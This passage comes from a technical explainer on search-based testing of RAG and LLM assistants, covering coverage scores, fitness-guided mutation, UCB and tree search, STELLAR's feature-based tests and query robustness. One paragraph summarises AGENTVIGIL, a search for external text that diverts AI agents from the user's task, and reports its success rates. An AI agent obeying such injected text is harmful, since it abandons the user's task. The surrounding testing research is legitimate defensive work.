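Chunk coverage cannot detect this kind of failure. A customer who asks "My headphones are faulty; who pays the postage, and when do I get my money?" needs chunks 13, 57 and 31 together. A set of tests can retrieve every chunk at least once, and so reach 100% coverage, without putting these three in the same prompt. The shop would have to track 161,700 combinations to measure coverage for sets of three chunks.

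### Coverage of topics

In *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, Broestl, Struever and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (2025) measure how well test questions cover a document collection without running the retriever. Their method embeds the chunks and the questions in the same space and removes questions that lie far from the rest. It then finds the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from each chunk to the nearest remaining question. Basic coverage is 1 minus the average of these distances.

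In the shop, the headphones question has a similarity of 0.81 with chunk 13 and 0.64 with chunk 31. If it is the only test, chunk 31 adds 0.64 to the topic score but nothing to chunk coverage, because it ranked fourth. A new question can also raise the topic score by being slightly more similar to many chunks, even if it brings no new chunk into a prompt.

Broestl and colleagues define two further scores. Weighted coverage groups the chunks into clusters, calculates the basic score within each, and weights each cluster by its share of the chunks. They intend the weights to emphasise large topics, but the cluster sizes cancel out in the formula, so the result always equals basic coverage. Multi-cluster coverage does differ from basic coverage, because it credits a cluster only with questions within a chosen distance of its centre. A cluster with no such question scores zero.

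The method was applied to a software product's documentation, which consisted of 415 chunks, using 31 test questions. Basic coverage was 69.4%, and four of the five clusters had gaps. A language model wrote additional questions on the missing themes, and coverage rose to 77.6%. In another trial, a text about birds was mixed into an investment fund's prospectus, and the five test questions were about the fund. The two clusters on the fund scored 86.5% and 87.4%, and the text about birds scored 43.2%.

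The score in the bird result was far from zero, even though no question had anything to do with birds, because two unrelated texts still have some similarity. A score of 69.4% therefore does not mean that the tests cover 69.4% of the documentation. Broestl and colleagues make the same point and recommend the score only for comparing sets of questions or parts of a collection. These comparisons are valid only when the scores come from the same embedding model, because some models place all texts closer together than others.

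A tester can calculate topic coverage while still writing questions, whereas chunk coverage requires retrieval logs. Topic coverage also reveals documents that do not belong in the collection, as it did with the birds. Chunk coverage reflects how *k*, competing chunks and any re-ranking affect what reaches the generator. Neither measure leads to questions about things the documents do not mention, such as a repair service the shop does not offer, so a tester has to add those separately, as RAGProbe and RAG-TESTER do.

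## How does a search start from seed inputs and refine them?

The coverage loop of Kim and colleagues uses feedback only to find chunks that the retriever has not yet returned. A search for failures also feeds back the fitness scores. For the shop's assistant, the loop runs as follows:

1. The tester fills a pool with seeds, such as questions generated from the chunks, questions from customer logs and questions that failed in the past.
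2. The program chooses a seed from the pool.
3. A language model mutates the seed, for example by rephrasing it.
4. The assistant answers the new candidate.
5. The program calculates the fitness score, and the oracle decides whether the answer is a failure.
6. The candidate joins the pool if its score is good enough. Otherwise the program discards it.
7. The program returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget of tests.

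Suppose the tester wants to know whether an ordinary question can push chunk 13, the hygiene rule, out of the prompt. A suitable fitness score is the margin in similarity between chunk 13 and the third-best of the other chunks, with smaller margins counting as better and a negative one meaning that chunk 13 has dropped out. With invented similarities for the new questions, the search might run like this:

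| Test | Question | Chunk 13 | Third-best other chunk | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | "Can I return opened headphones?" | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 | Starting point |
| 1, from the seed | "Do you take back opened headphones?" | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.21 | Discard |
| 2, from the seed | "I've opened my headphones. Can I still get a refund?" | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 | Keep |
| 3, from test 2 | "How soon will I get a refund for the headphones I opened?" | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | Keep |
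| 4, from test 3 | "I'm sending back the headphones I opened. Who pays the postage, and when do I get my refund?" | 0.65 | 0.69 | −0.04 | Chunk 13 drops out |

In test 4, the generator receives chunks 12, 31 and 57. It can explain the postage and the refund correctly and still mislead the customer, because the prompt does not include the shop's policy of refusing opened headphones.

### When small steps help

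Random testing rarely finds a small failure region. If a region contains one in every 100,000 inputs, 1,000 independent random tests have about a 1% chance of hitting it at least once (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰). It takes about 69,000 tests to have an even chance.

Now suppose that the margin shrinks in five stages on the way to the failure region. One random question in ten has a margin small enough for the first stage, a tenth of those have one small enough for the second, and so on until the fifth stage, which is the failure region itself. Random testing still needs 100,000 tests on average. A search that keeps its best seeds reaches the first stage after about ten random tests. If one mutation in ten then moves a seed to the next stage, the remaining four stages take about 40 more tests, for a total of about 50. Even if only one mutation in 1,000 did so, the search would need about 4,000 tests.

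This saving disappears if the score is flat outside the region. If a tester scores a wrong answer 1 and a correct answer 0, every passing question gets the same score, so step 6 has no basis for choosing test 3 over test 1. The search can then do worse than random testing, because it uses its tests on rewordings of its seeds while the failures may lie elsewhere.

Conventional software has the same problem. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a replication study, found that when a search tests a whole system, most small changes to an input leave its score unchanged. These plateaus were more common than in tests of single units of code, and they hindered the search. One common cause was a yes-or-no value inside the program, which doesn't show how close an input came to changing it. A judge model that returns only "pass" or "fail" is likely to create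 plateaus for the same reason.

A tester can give the search a finer score than right or wrong by having a judge grade answers from 1 to 5, or by running each question several times and using the share of wrong answers. Repeated runs multiply the compute needed, though, and with only a few per question, the search would sometimes discard a promising seed by chance.

A slope also helps only with the failures it measures. The margin of chunk 13 leads the search to questions for which the retriever misses the rule, but it is little help in finding cases where chunk 13 is in the prompt and the generator repeats the 30-day rule anyway. If longer questions tend to lower the similarity to chunk 13, a search guided by the margin alone will also drift towards long, rambling questions that few customers would ask. The program therefore needs a separate check that each candidate is still a plausible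 question.

### Promising seeds and little-tried seeds

After a few rounds the pool holds many seeds, and always rewriting the best one is risky. Its neighbourhood may contain no failure, and a seed that did badly in its only two trials may have been unlucky. A gambler with several slot machines faces the same choice between the machine that has paid best so far and the ones he has hardly tried. In 2002, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed a family of rules for this problem, known as upper confidence bounds or UCB. A simple version gives each seed the value

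mean score + √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the seed, *N* is the total number of trials for all seeds, and ln is the natural logarithm. The program chooses the seed with the highest value. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries a seed more often and grows slowly while it tries others.

Suppose seed A, the question about opened headphones, has a mean score of 0.3 over 10 trials, on a scale where 1 is a clear failure. Seed B, "Who pays if I send something back?", has a mean of 0.2 over 2 trials. Then *N* is 12, and ln 12 is about 2.48.

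- Seed A: 0.3 + √(2.48/10) = 0.3 + 0.50 = 0.80
- Seed B: 0.2 + √(2.48/2) = 0.2 + 1.11 = 1.31

The program chooses B although its mean is lower. If B's new trials also average 0.2, the program tries B six times in a row before returning to A.

A tester can change the weight of the bonus by multiplying the square root by a constant *c*, which is 1 in this example. If *c* is below about 0.16, the program chooses A. A large constant spreads the trials almost evenly, and a very small one may keep the search on an early favourite for a long time.

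### Does the feedback find more failures?

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) used this rule with *c* = 1 to test GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. The assistants received the transcript with each question, so there was no retriever to test. The search chose between kinds of reasoning that a question might require, such as recalling who said something or listing every item on a subject. In each of 20 rounds, a planning model used the earlier results to pick which kinds to try, and a second model wrote ten questions. A judge model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a grade of 3 or lower on either counted as a failure. Near misses earned half credit in the rule, which helped guide the search toward failures.

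The comparison covered five transcripts, with three runs each and up to 200 questions per run:

| How the search chose its questions | Answers that failed | Tokens per failure found | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 7.1% | 2.14 million | 34.5 |
| Full search, one question at a time | 6.5% | 3.05 million | 153.3 |
| Full search without the UCB scores | 6.2% | 2.27 million | 33.1 |
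| All 200 questions written at the start | 4.5% | 3.93 million | 6.1 |
| Kinds of reasoning picked at random | 2.9% | 5.27 million | 14.6 |

Comparing the full search with a model that wrote all its questions at once, without any feedback, gives a better estimate of what feedback added than comparing it with random choice. The full search found about 1.6 times as many failures as that model, or roughly 14 per run instead of 9, and the failures it found were somewhat more severe. Khairy and colleagues emphasise that the full search found 2.5 times as many failures as random choice, but random choice was a weak baseline that did worse than the model without feedback.

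The full search and random choice performed about equally in the first round, each finding fewer than one failure. The full search found more in later rounds, which is consistent with the planning model learning from the results.

Removing the UCB scores lowered the rate by 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance with only five transcripts. The scores may have made little difference because of the size of the bonus. After 200 questions, a kind of reasoning with ten trials has a bonus of √(ln 200/10), or 0.73, which is large compared with the failure rates in this experiment. If trials were assigned by score alone, a kind of reasoning with a mean 0.1 higher would get only about 13 trials for every 10 that another got, so a smaller constant is worth trying on a system that rarely fails. The planning model also had the earlier results in its input with or without the scores, and could use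 them to choose what to try next.

Choosing questions one at a time, with the latest result available each time, was no better than choosing ten together and took more than four times as long. A team can therefore test in batches without losing much.

### A tree of seeds and descendants

In the shop's search, test 4 came from test 3, which came from test 2. If test 4 fails, the tests that led to it should get part of the credit. A flat list of seeds doesn't record which test led to which. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records this in a tree, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play board games.

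Each node of the tree is a question that the system has already answered. The node stores *N*, the number of tests generated from it or its descendants, and *E*, the number of those tests that failed. To choose a question to mutate, the program starts at the root and applies the UCB rule to the current node's children, with *E*/*N* as the mean score and the parent's *N* inside the logarithm. It moves to the child with the highest UCB value and repeats this until it reaches a node that has room for another child, then mutates that node's question. After testing the new question, it adds one to *N* at every node on the path, and also to *E* if the answer was wrong.

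In a new tree for the shop, *c* = 1 and each node has room for three children. Seed A has produced 8 tests and 3 failures, and seed B has produced 4 tests and 1 failure. Their values are 0.375 + √(ln 12/8) = 0.93 for A and 0.25 + √(ln 12/4) = 1.04 for B, so the program moves to B. B already has three children, all of which passed, so it has no room for more. One of them, B1, later produced a child that failed. B1 therefore has *N* = 1 and *E* = 1, and its value is 1 + √(ln 4/1) = 2.18. The other two children have produced no tests, so the program treats their *N* as 1 to avoid dividing by zero, which gives each a value of 1.18. The program chooses B1 and mutates it again. If the new test passes, B1's failure rate falls from 1 to 0.5, B's falls from 0.25 to 0.2, and the next choice may lead back to A.

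ProbeLLM adds a choice at the top of the tree between broad rewriting, which looks for subjects unlike those already tested, and local rewriting, which makes small changes to a question. The experiments covered 12 language models, with 100 tests for each of five benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and the models answered between 31% and 90% of them wrongly. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ProbeLLM produced error rates of 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for the rival method AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for another, PAIR.

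These rates are a poor guide to how often the models fail in general, because every search started from benchmark questions that the model had already got wrong. Error rates rose with depth on four of the five benchmarks, which is better evidence that the tree helps. This does not prove that each mutation made its question harder, because the program extends the branches that have already produced failures, so its deepest questions come from its most productive seeds. Either explanation is encouraging for a tester with a limited budget. The balance between broad and local rewriting showed no consistent relation to the error rate, which fits the finding of Khairy and colleagues that the details of the selection rule matter less than having feedback at all.

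### What the starting pool rules out

A mutation that preserves a question's meaning also preserves its subject. If every seed in the shop's pool is about headphones, rephrasing the seeds will never lead to chunk 78, which contains the rule on shipping lithium batteries. Mutations that change the subject can reach it, but they change the question so much that the old question's score is a poor predictor of the new one's.

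The choice of starting inputs also matters in fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) showed that the choice of starting files changed how many crashes a fuzzer found and which of several fuzzers performed best. In *Selecting Initial Seeds for Better JVM Fuzzing* (2024), which tested the software that runs Java programs, three collections of starting programs led to 19, 14 and 8 inconsistencies that the other two did not.

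*Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (2019) argues that collecting as many starting files as possible is not the best approach. If the shop has a budget of 1,000 tests, 20 seeds get about 50 tests each. With 500 seeds, each gets only two, and one of those may go on running the seed itself, so the search hardly refines anything. Generating one seed from each of the 100 chunks is a reasonable compromise, because every subject in the collection has a starting point and each seed still gets about ten tests.

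Old failures are attractive seeds, but their value depends on which system produced them. Khairy and colleagues tested the questions that each OpenAI model failed on the other two. The weaker models also failed 51% to 54% of the questions that GPT-5.2-chat failed, whereas GPT-5.2-chat failed only 17% to 20% of the questions that the weaker models failed. A team that upgrades its generator can therefore expect most of its old failing questions to pass. Those questions can still be useful starting points for mutation, but they don't cover failures that the new generator introduces.

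In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the starting pool in a security test. They searched for external text that diverts AI agents from the user's task when the agents read it. On two benchmarks, the attacks found by the search succeeded in 71% of cases against an agent based on o3-mini and 70% against one based on GPT-4o, compared with 38% and 36% for existing handwritten attacks. The starting pool alone reached 63% and 54%, so it accounted for about three quarters of the gain over handwritten attacks on o3-mini and half on GPT-4o. When the search started from the handwritten attacks instead, it stopped improving after about four of the ten rounds.

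The score can confine a search in a similar way if it is based on known failures. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a search over rewordings of 241 exam questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly. The score was fitted to earlier failures and stayed fixed, and the search did not use whether the model got the reworded questions wrong. After three rounds and 25,691 scored candidates, the score had picked out rewordings that were more likely to fail, but the search found no new type of rewording that caused failures. It supplied more examples of known weaknesses, which are useful for measuring those weaknesses but of little help in finding unknown ones.

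### Stochastic error ascent: following errors through a knowledge base

A search can also move from document to document instead of changing the wording. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, stochastic error ascent, which searches a copy of Wikipedia with 7.1 million documents for facts that a language model gets wrong. The search was limited to 20,000 calls to the model, fewer than three per thousand documents, so it could not test every document.

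The method assumes that errors cluster by subject. A model that knows little about one minor cycling race probably knows little about the next one. The search proceeds in rounds:

1. It takes an initial set of paragraphs, and a language model writes questions from them.
2. The model under test answers from memory, without seeing the paragraphs.
3. The program keeps the paragraphs whose questions produced errors.
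4. It looks for the documents most similar to those paragraphs, and then for the most similar paragraphs within those documents. Working in two stages saves it from comparing every paragraph in the collection.
5. It tests the new paragraphs in the same way and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

The program also records which failing paragraph led to each new one. These links form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that they run one way and never loop back. Like the tree in ProbeLLM, the graph shows which starting points keep leading to errors. Song and colleagues use it to identify systematic weaknesses as well as single mistakes.

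This method has no fitness score for an untested paragraph, so it ranks the paragraph by its similarity to those on which the model has already failed. This avoids the flat fitness landscape as long as the initial set contains some errors, but it also makes the search dependent on that set. The search may miss a subject on which the model is badly wrong if nothing in the initial set resembles it and no chain of similar errors leads to it.

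Song and colleagues compared their search with two other methods. It found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which one language model invents tasks to explore another's abilities, and it cut the cost per error by a factor of 599. These figures overstate the advantage because they compare failing paragraphs with failed tasks, and a method that invents varied tasks will naturally produce fewer tests than one that draws questions from millions of documents. The other method, AutoBencher, also uses a language model to build difficult test questions. The search found only 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher did, and its cost per error was about a ninth as high. This smaller gain is still useful, and it is the better guide for a tester deciding whether to adopt the method.

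Song and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time, on four models. They conclude that each component contributes to the result. Neither the ablations nor the comparisons show how many separate weaknesses the search found, because a method that always moves to similar paragraphs can find many errors that share one cause.

Stochastic error ascent tests the knowledge stored in a model, but a retrieval-augmented system is built so that the model doesn't have to rely on that knowledge. If the shop's assistant has chunk 31 in its prompt, it doesn't matter that the five-day refund wasn't in the model's training data. The idea that the method would also work on such a system is therefore an inference, and there are arguments for and against it.

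One argument for searching near known failures is that chunks with similar vectors compete for the same questions. If a new advice page on headphones pushes chunk 13 out of the top three, it may also push out a neighbouring chunk on earphones, and a search that moves from one failing chunk to its nearest neighbours would find this quickly. Failures in the generator may not follow subjects as closely. An assistant that overlooks exceptions introduced by "unless" will do so in both the returns policy and the delivery terms, whose vectors can be far apart.

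Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant passage along with 1,000 questions that had produced errors, and it answered only 28.6% of them correctly. If the questions are sound, most of these errors would remain even with perfect retrieval, and a search for gaps in knowledge would also find passages that a generator misreads. Alternatively, some of the expected answers may be wrong or the questions ambiguous, in which case no passage could help. Song and colleagues report that human reviewers rated the generated questions highly, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out for the questions GPT-4o still got wrong. A tester who tries the method on a document collection should first check by hand a sample of the questions that the model still gets wrong when given the relevant passage.

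## How can a search vary the questions users ask?

A language model that rephrases a seed question usually changes several things at once. "Hey, any chance of my money back on headphones I've already opened?" differs from "Can I return opened headphones?" in tone, length and vocabulary, and it is about a refund instead of a return. If the assistant answers the new question wrongly, the tester cannot tell which change caused the error, so the search cannot apply that change to other questions.

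In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) describe every question as a list of features, such as its subject, its tone and the errors in it. The search changes the list, and a language model writes a question to match. The team, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, ran its retrieval tests on in-car assistants that find restaurants and other places for drivers.

### Features in place of sentences

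The features fall into three groups. The last column shows how a tester might adapt them to the shop.

| Group | In the navigation tests | For the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Type of venue, cuisine, price, rating, parking, payment | Product, opened or unopened, days since delivery, what the customer wants |
| Style | Politeness, slang, implicitness, how far the driver speaks to the assistant as if to a person | The same |
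| Perturbation | Missing words, filler words, homophones | Missing words, misspellings |

Homophones are words that sound alike, such as "Thai" and "tie". Drivers speak, but the tests use text, so the tests include homophones to imitate speech recognition errors.

Each feature has a short list of permitted values, and the 13 features of the navigation tests allow 11,664,000 combinations. Testing them all at five seconds each would take almost two years. A single run in these experiments had time for about 1,000 tests.

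STELLAR converts the values to numbers so that a standard optimisation program can handle them. Ratings have an order, so 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and a mutation is more likely to move a rating to a nearby value than to a distant one. Cuisines have no order, so their numbers are only labels, and a mutation can replace Italian with any other cuisine. Rules then remove combinations that make no sense, such as a hospital with a cuisine.

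GPT-4o-mini turns the finished list into a request of at most 12 words. Its prompt contains ten example requests, five written by hand and five retrieved from a collection of recorded dialogues. In one published example, the values "bar", "Italian", "rating 4", "polite" and "no perturbation" became "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

### Two scores for each answer

The assistant replies with a short text and a structured record of the venues it found. STELLAR scores the two parts separately, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

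The response score rates the text. A judge model, whose verdicts matched those of human raters only imperfectly, grades three things on three levels each: whether the text addresses the request (*R*), how direct it is (*D*), and whether it offers a next step (*F*). The score is

0.55*R* + 0.30*D* + 0.15*F*.

The weights come from a statistical fit to the overall verdicts of ten BMW participants. If the three levels count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a relevant and concise answer with no next step scores 0.85.

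The match score compares the venue with the requested features. The type of venue has a weight of 2 and every other feature a weight of 1. The program adds up the weights of the features that match, giving partial credit for numbers that are close, and divides the sum by the total weight. If the assistant returns several venues, only the best one counts. If no suitable venue exists and the assistant returns none, the score is 1.

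A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

### One generation with two restaurant requests

Suppose the search starts with requests A and B in the table below, both for a restaurant with parking. It produces C and D from them in two steps:

1. Crossover exchanges feature values between the parents. Here it swaps the two ratings, so the Thai request now specifies a rating of 4 and the Italian one a rating of 5.
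2. Mutation changes single values at random. In the navigation tests, each feature had a 7% chance of mutating, so a request with 13 features changed in about one of them on average. Here the Thai request gains a homophone, and the Italian one stays as it is.

| Request | Sentence | Response score | Match score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Could you find an Italian restaurant with parking, rated 4?" | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass |
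| B | "Hook me up with Thai food, rated 5, with parking." | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pass |
| C | "Hook me up with tie food, rated 4, with parking." | 0.85 | 0.60 | Fail |
| D | "Could you find an Italian restaurant with parking, rated 5?" | 0.70 | 1.00 | Fail |

For B, the assistant finds a Thai restaurant with the right rating but no parking, which earns 4 of the 5 points. For C, it suggests a Chinese restaurant without parking, which earns 3. For D, it finds the right restaurant but describes it at great length, so the response score loses the 0.30 for directness.

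The search now selects which requests to keep, favouring low scores because they indicate poor answers. Adding the two scores would favour C (1.45) and B (1.65) over D (1.70), although B passed and D failed.

STELLAR uses a standard algorithm called NSGA-II, which compares requests on each score separately instead of adding the scores. One request dominates another if it scores no higher on either measure and lower on at least one. C dominates B because their response scores are equal and C's match score is lower. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because C has the lower match score and D has the lower response score. No other request dominates either of them, so they form the first rank and both survive if there is room for two.

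The real population had 20 requests. When only part of a rank fits in the population, the algorithm keeps the requests whose scores are farthest from their neighbours' in that rank. This leaves some requests that do badly on the response, some that do badly on the match and some in between. The survivors become the parents of the next generation.

### What the 0.75 rule counts as a failure

Request B passed although the assistant ignored the requirement for parking. With these weights, if a request contains at least two requirements besides the type of venue, the assistant can ignore one of them and still pass on match, because the match score cannot fall below 0.75. Sorokin and colleagues introduce their method with a driver who wants an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, and give a Chinese restaurant as an example of a wrong answer. If that restaurant has the right rating, it scores at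 least 0.75 and passes on match, though the judge of the response might still mark it down.

Under the rule, a relevant answer that ends with a helpful next step also fails if it is long-winded, as with D. The failure count therefore combines wrong venues with long-winded answers, which may suit a car maker that wants short spoken answers but would not suit every tester.

The shop could keep the average as the search's fitness score, since it shows when an answer gets worse, and use a stricter oracle that fails any answer with even one wrong condition.

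### The navigation experiments

The tests covered two systems. One is open source and selects venues from a fixed collection of Yelp listings. The other is an industrial system from BMW that finds venues through online services and can also access the car manual and the vehicle's state.

Sorokin and colleagues compared the search with two baselines that used the same features. One chose values at random. The other, a combinatorial method, aimed to include every combination of values for any four features. Each method had three hours, and each experiment consisted of six runs. The language models listed in the set-up are GPT-4o, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3, but the results also include Mistral 7B. The researchers had excluded several small models after trials in which those models failed more than 90% of the tests, which leaves a search little to improve on.

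The share of the search's tests that failed ranged from 24% for GPT-5-Chat to 39% for Mistral 7B, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o in between. On average, this failure ratio was about 2.5 times that of the baselines, and the differences were statistically significant.

In September 2026, the same team published *STELLAR-D*, a version that also rewards variety, in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. The experiments included a rerun of the original search with newer models and two-hour budgets. These are the average numbers of failures over six runs:

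| System | Model | Search | Combinatorial | Random | Search compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | 72 | 71 | 2.1 times |
| Open source | GPT-4o | 47 | 22 | 22 | 2.2 times |
| Open source | GPT-5 | 209 | 49 | 56 | 3.7 times |
| Industrial | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 245 | 144 | 148 | 1.7 times |
| Industrial | GPT-4o | 152 | 97 | 103 | 1.5 times |
| Industrial | GPT-5 | 191 | 126 | 123 | 1.6 times |

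The search came first in all six cases, but its lead was smaller on the industrial system, where random requests already exposed more than 100 failures in two hours. Results can also vary greatly between runs. For GPT-4o on the open-source system, the average was 47 failures with a standard deviation of 24, so a team that runs the search only once may see little advantage over random testing.

The combinatorial baseline did no better than random choice, so covering many combinations was evidently not enough to find more failures. The gain came from using the results of earlier tests. It is less clear whether features are the best way to use those results, because all three methods worked with features and neither set of experiments compared STELLAR with a search that mutates sentences directly.

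Sorokin and colleagues also sorted the failures of the industrial system into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years of experience in testing such systems, who had not seen two of the types before. In one, an altered word made the assistant misread the name of a place and look for an "ae supermarket". In the other, it gave the driver technical instructions about setting a filter. The search found 83% of all failures of the first type and 60% of the second, and Sorokin and colleagues consider it especially good at finding both.

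The claim is convincing only for the misread names. The search found 2.5 times as many failures as each of the two baselines, so it would account for 2.5/4.5, or 56%, of the failures of a typical type even if it were no better at finding that type than others. Its largest share was 91%, for failed calls to the assistant's server. Certain requests may trigger these failures, but an outage during the search's runs would also have produced them. Rerunning the same requests later would show whether the requests were the cause.

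### Why a ratio of 24% is not a failure rate in use

The search deliberately concentrates its tests where it has already found poor answers, so its failure ratio depends on how well it searches as well as on how good the assistant is. A driver with GPT-5-Chat in the car should therefore not expect a quarter of all requests to fail.

Suppose an assistant fails 40% of requests with a homophone error and 5% of all others. If 2% of real requests contain such an error, users meet a failure rate of 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5%, or 5.7%. A random tester who puts such errors in a third of the tests would measure a failure rate of about 17% for the same assistant. If a search has found the weakness and puts the errors in 80% of its tests, the measured rate would be 33%.

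Even the random baseline does not estimate how often the system would fail in real use, because it draws values from the tester's lists without matching how often drivers use each one. Comparing models by their search ratios is also risky, because the search adapts to each model, so GPT-5-Chat and Mistral 7B answered different questions. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same questions.

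Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, tested an industrial in-car assistant with six language models in more than 8,500 simulated conversations. The failure rate was 19.2% with an ordinary simulated driver and 82.7% with one that deliberately added many conditions, changed the subject or made dangerous requests.

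### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can also apply the same fixed changes to every question instead of searching. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) took between 378 and 1,496 questions from each of three public datasets and produced five altered versions of every question for each of five kinds of change. For three kinds, GPT-4o rewrote the questions to be more formal, to be more ambiguous or to include redundant information. For the other two kinds, a program added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words.

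The table shows two of the four retrievers tested: BGE, which uses embeddings, and BM25, which matches keywords. The figures are Recall@5, the percentage of relevant passages that the retriever places in its top five.

| Dataset and retriever | Original | Formal | Ambiguous | Redundant | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
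| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 33.0 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Every change lowered recall in every row, and a formal tone lowered it least. Redundant information hurt keyword matching far more than embeddings, especially on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, where BM25 lost 45% of its recall and BGE only 8%. Perçin and colleagues also conclude that keyword retrievers are more robust to typing errors, but this depends on how one measures the loss. On Natural Questions with 25% typos, BM25 lost fewer percentage points than BGE but a larger share of its recall (52% compared with 47%), because it started much lower.

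Applying fixed changes to questions makes it easier to locate the cause of a failure. Perçin and colleagues tested three generators (7 to 8 billion parameters) with no documents, with only the correct passages, and with whatever the retriever returned. The generators mostly recovered from the lighter typing errors when given the correct passages, so those errors did harm mainly by making retrieval worse. On BioASQ with BGE as the retriever, redundant and ambiguous wording hurt the final answers more than the small drop in recall would suggest, so replacing the retriever would help little in that case.

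Testers can also reuse the same altered questions after every change to the system, which makes the results comparable over time. But they spend as much effort on harmless alterations as on harmful ones, and Perçin and colleagues applied only one kind of alteration at a time. Their tests would miss a failure that occurs only when a question combines slang, a homophone and three conditions.

The two approaches work well in sequence, since a search can find the failing combination and the tester can then undo its features one by one. If "Hook me up with Thai food, rated 4, with parking" passes repeatedly, the homophone was necessary for C to fail. If it still fails, the tester restores the polite tone next.

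Undoing a single feature is hard because a language model rarely changes only one property of a sentence. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 5,000 questions from each of four datasets in a less formal style, using three different prompts. On questions from Bing's search logs, the recall of one retriever, Contriever, fell by 40%. But the informal versions were also nearly 14 tokens longer on average. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" gained a greeting and a remark about being curious. The extra words may therefore account for as much of the drop as the informality does, which a tester could check by also testing an equally long formal version.

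### What the features leave out

A search over features can find only failures that those features can express. BMW's experts chose the style features after reviewing real requests from drivers, but the 12-word limit excludes rambling requests from people who are thinking aloud. The content features come from the venue database, so they never lead to subjects that the database does not cover. The failure counts also exclude tests in which the response was poor but no suitable venue existed, so they provide little evidence of how the assistants handle requests they cannot satisfy.

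For the shop, a missing feature could leave the hygiene rule untested. If the tester lists products and delivery dates but omits "opened or unopened", the search may try every product with every tone and misspelling without ever generating a question about opened goods.

People also combine variations in ways that a list of variations does not cover. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had 12 people write two new versions of each of 600 questions, and compared these with six kinds of machine-made variation. They tested adaptive systems, in which the language model decides whether to look anything up. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the human rewrites reversed that decision in up to 55% of cases, although the meaning of the question had not changed.

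The human rewrites also made answers much less accurate. On a dataset of multi-step questions, one system using Llama 3.1 8B answered 37.6% of the original questions correctly, 23.0% of those with machine-made spelling errors and 17.9% of the human rewrites. Human rewrites lowered accuracy more than spelling errors in three of the four configurations that Jang and colleagues tested with this retriever. Each dataset had only 100 rewritten questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. Still, testers who have real questions should compare them with the generated ones before relying on a list of features.

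A search over single requests also leaves out conversations. In an example from Negi and colleagues, a driver wants to reach Marienplatz, a square in Munich, without paying tolls, then adds that she would like to avoid motorways. The assistant keeps proposing the same motorway route, even after she repeats both conditions. It might still handle "Navigate to Marienplatz" correctly as a single request. To find such a failure, the search would need features for the order in which conditions appear and for what the user says after a wrong answer.

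### When the question does not match its features

The match score compares the venue with the feature list, so it is meaningful only if the sentence expresses that list. Suppose GPT-4o-mini leaves out the parking requirement, and a word deletion removes "Thai". The assistant then returns a well-rated Italian restaurant without parking. This is a good answer to the sentence, but it scores 0.60 and counts as a failure.

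Two BMW experts checked 50 generated requests for such errors and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. They probably gave partial credit, because if each had marked every request either valid or invalid, the average would be a whole percentage. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

Even an error rate of 6.5% can matter, because invalid requests are more likely than valid ones to end up among the failures. In a run of 1,000 tests with a failure ratio of 24%, about 65 requests would be invalid. If all of them failed, they would make up 27% of the 240 failures. This is the worst case, since some errors leave the right answer unchanged, but the share could grow during a search. If slang and vague wording cause GPT-4o-mini to drop conditions, these features lower the match score, and the search selects them for the next generation. The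 search then gets better at causing errors in the model that writes the questions, while the tester believes that it is finding weaknesses in the assistant.

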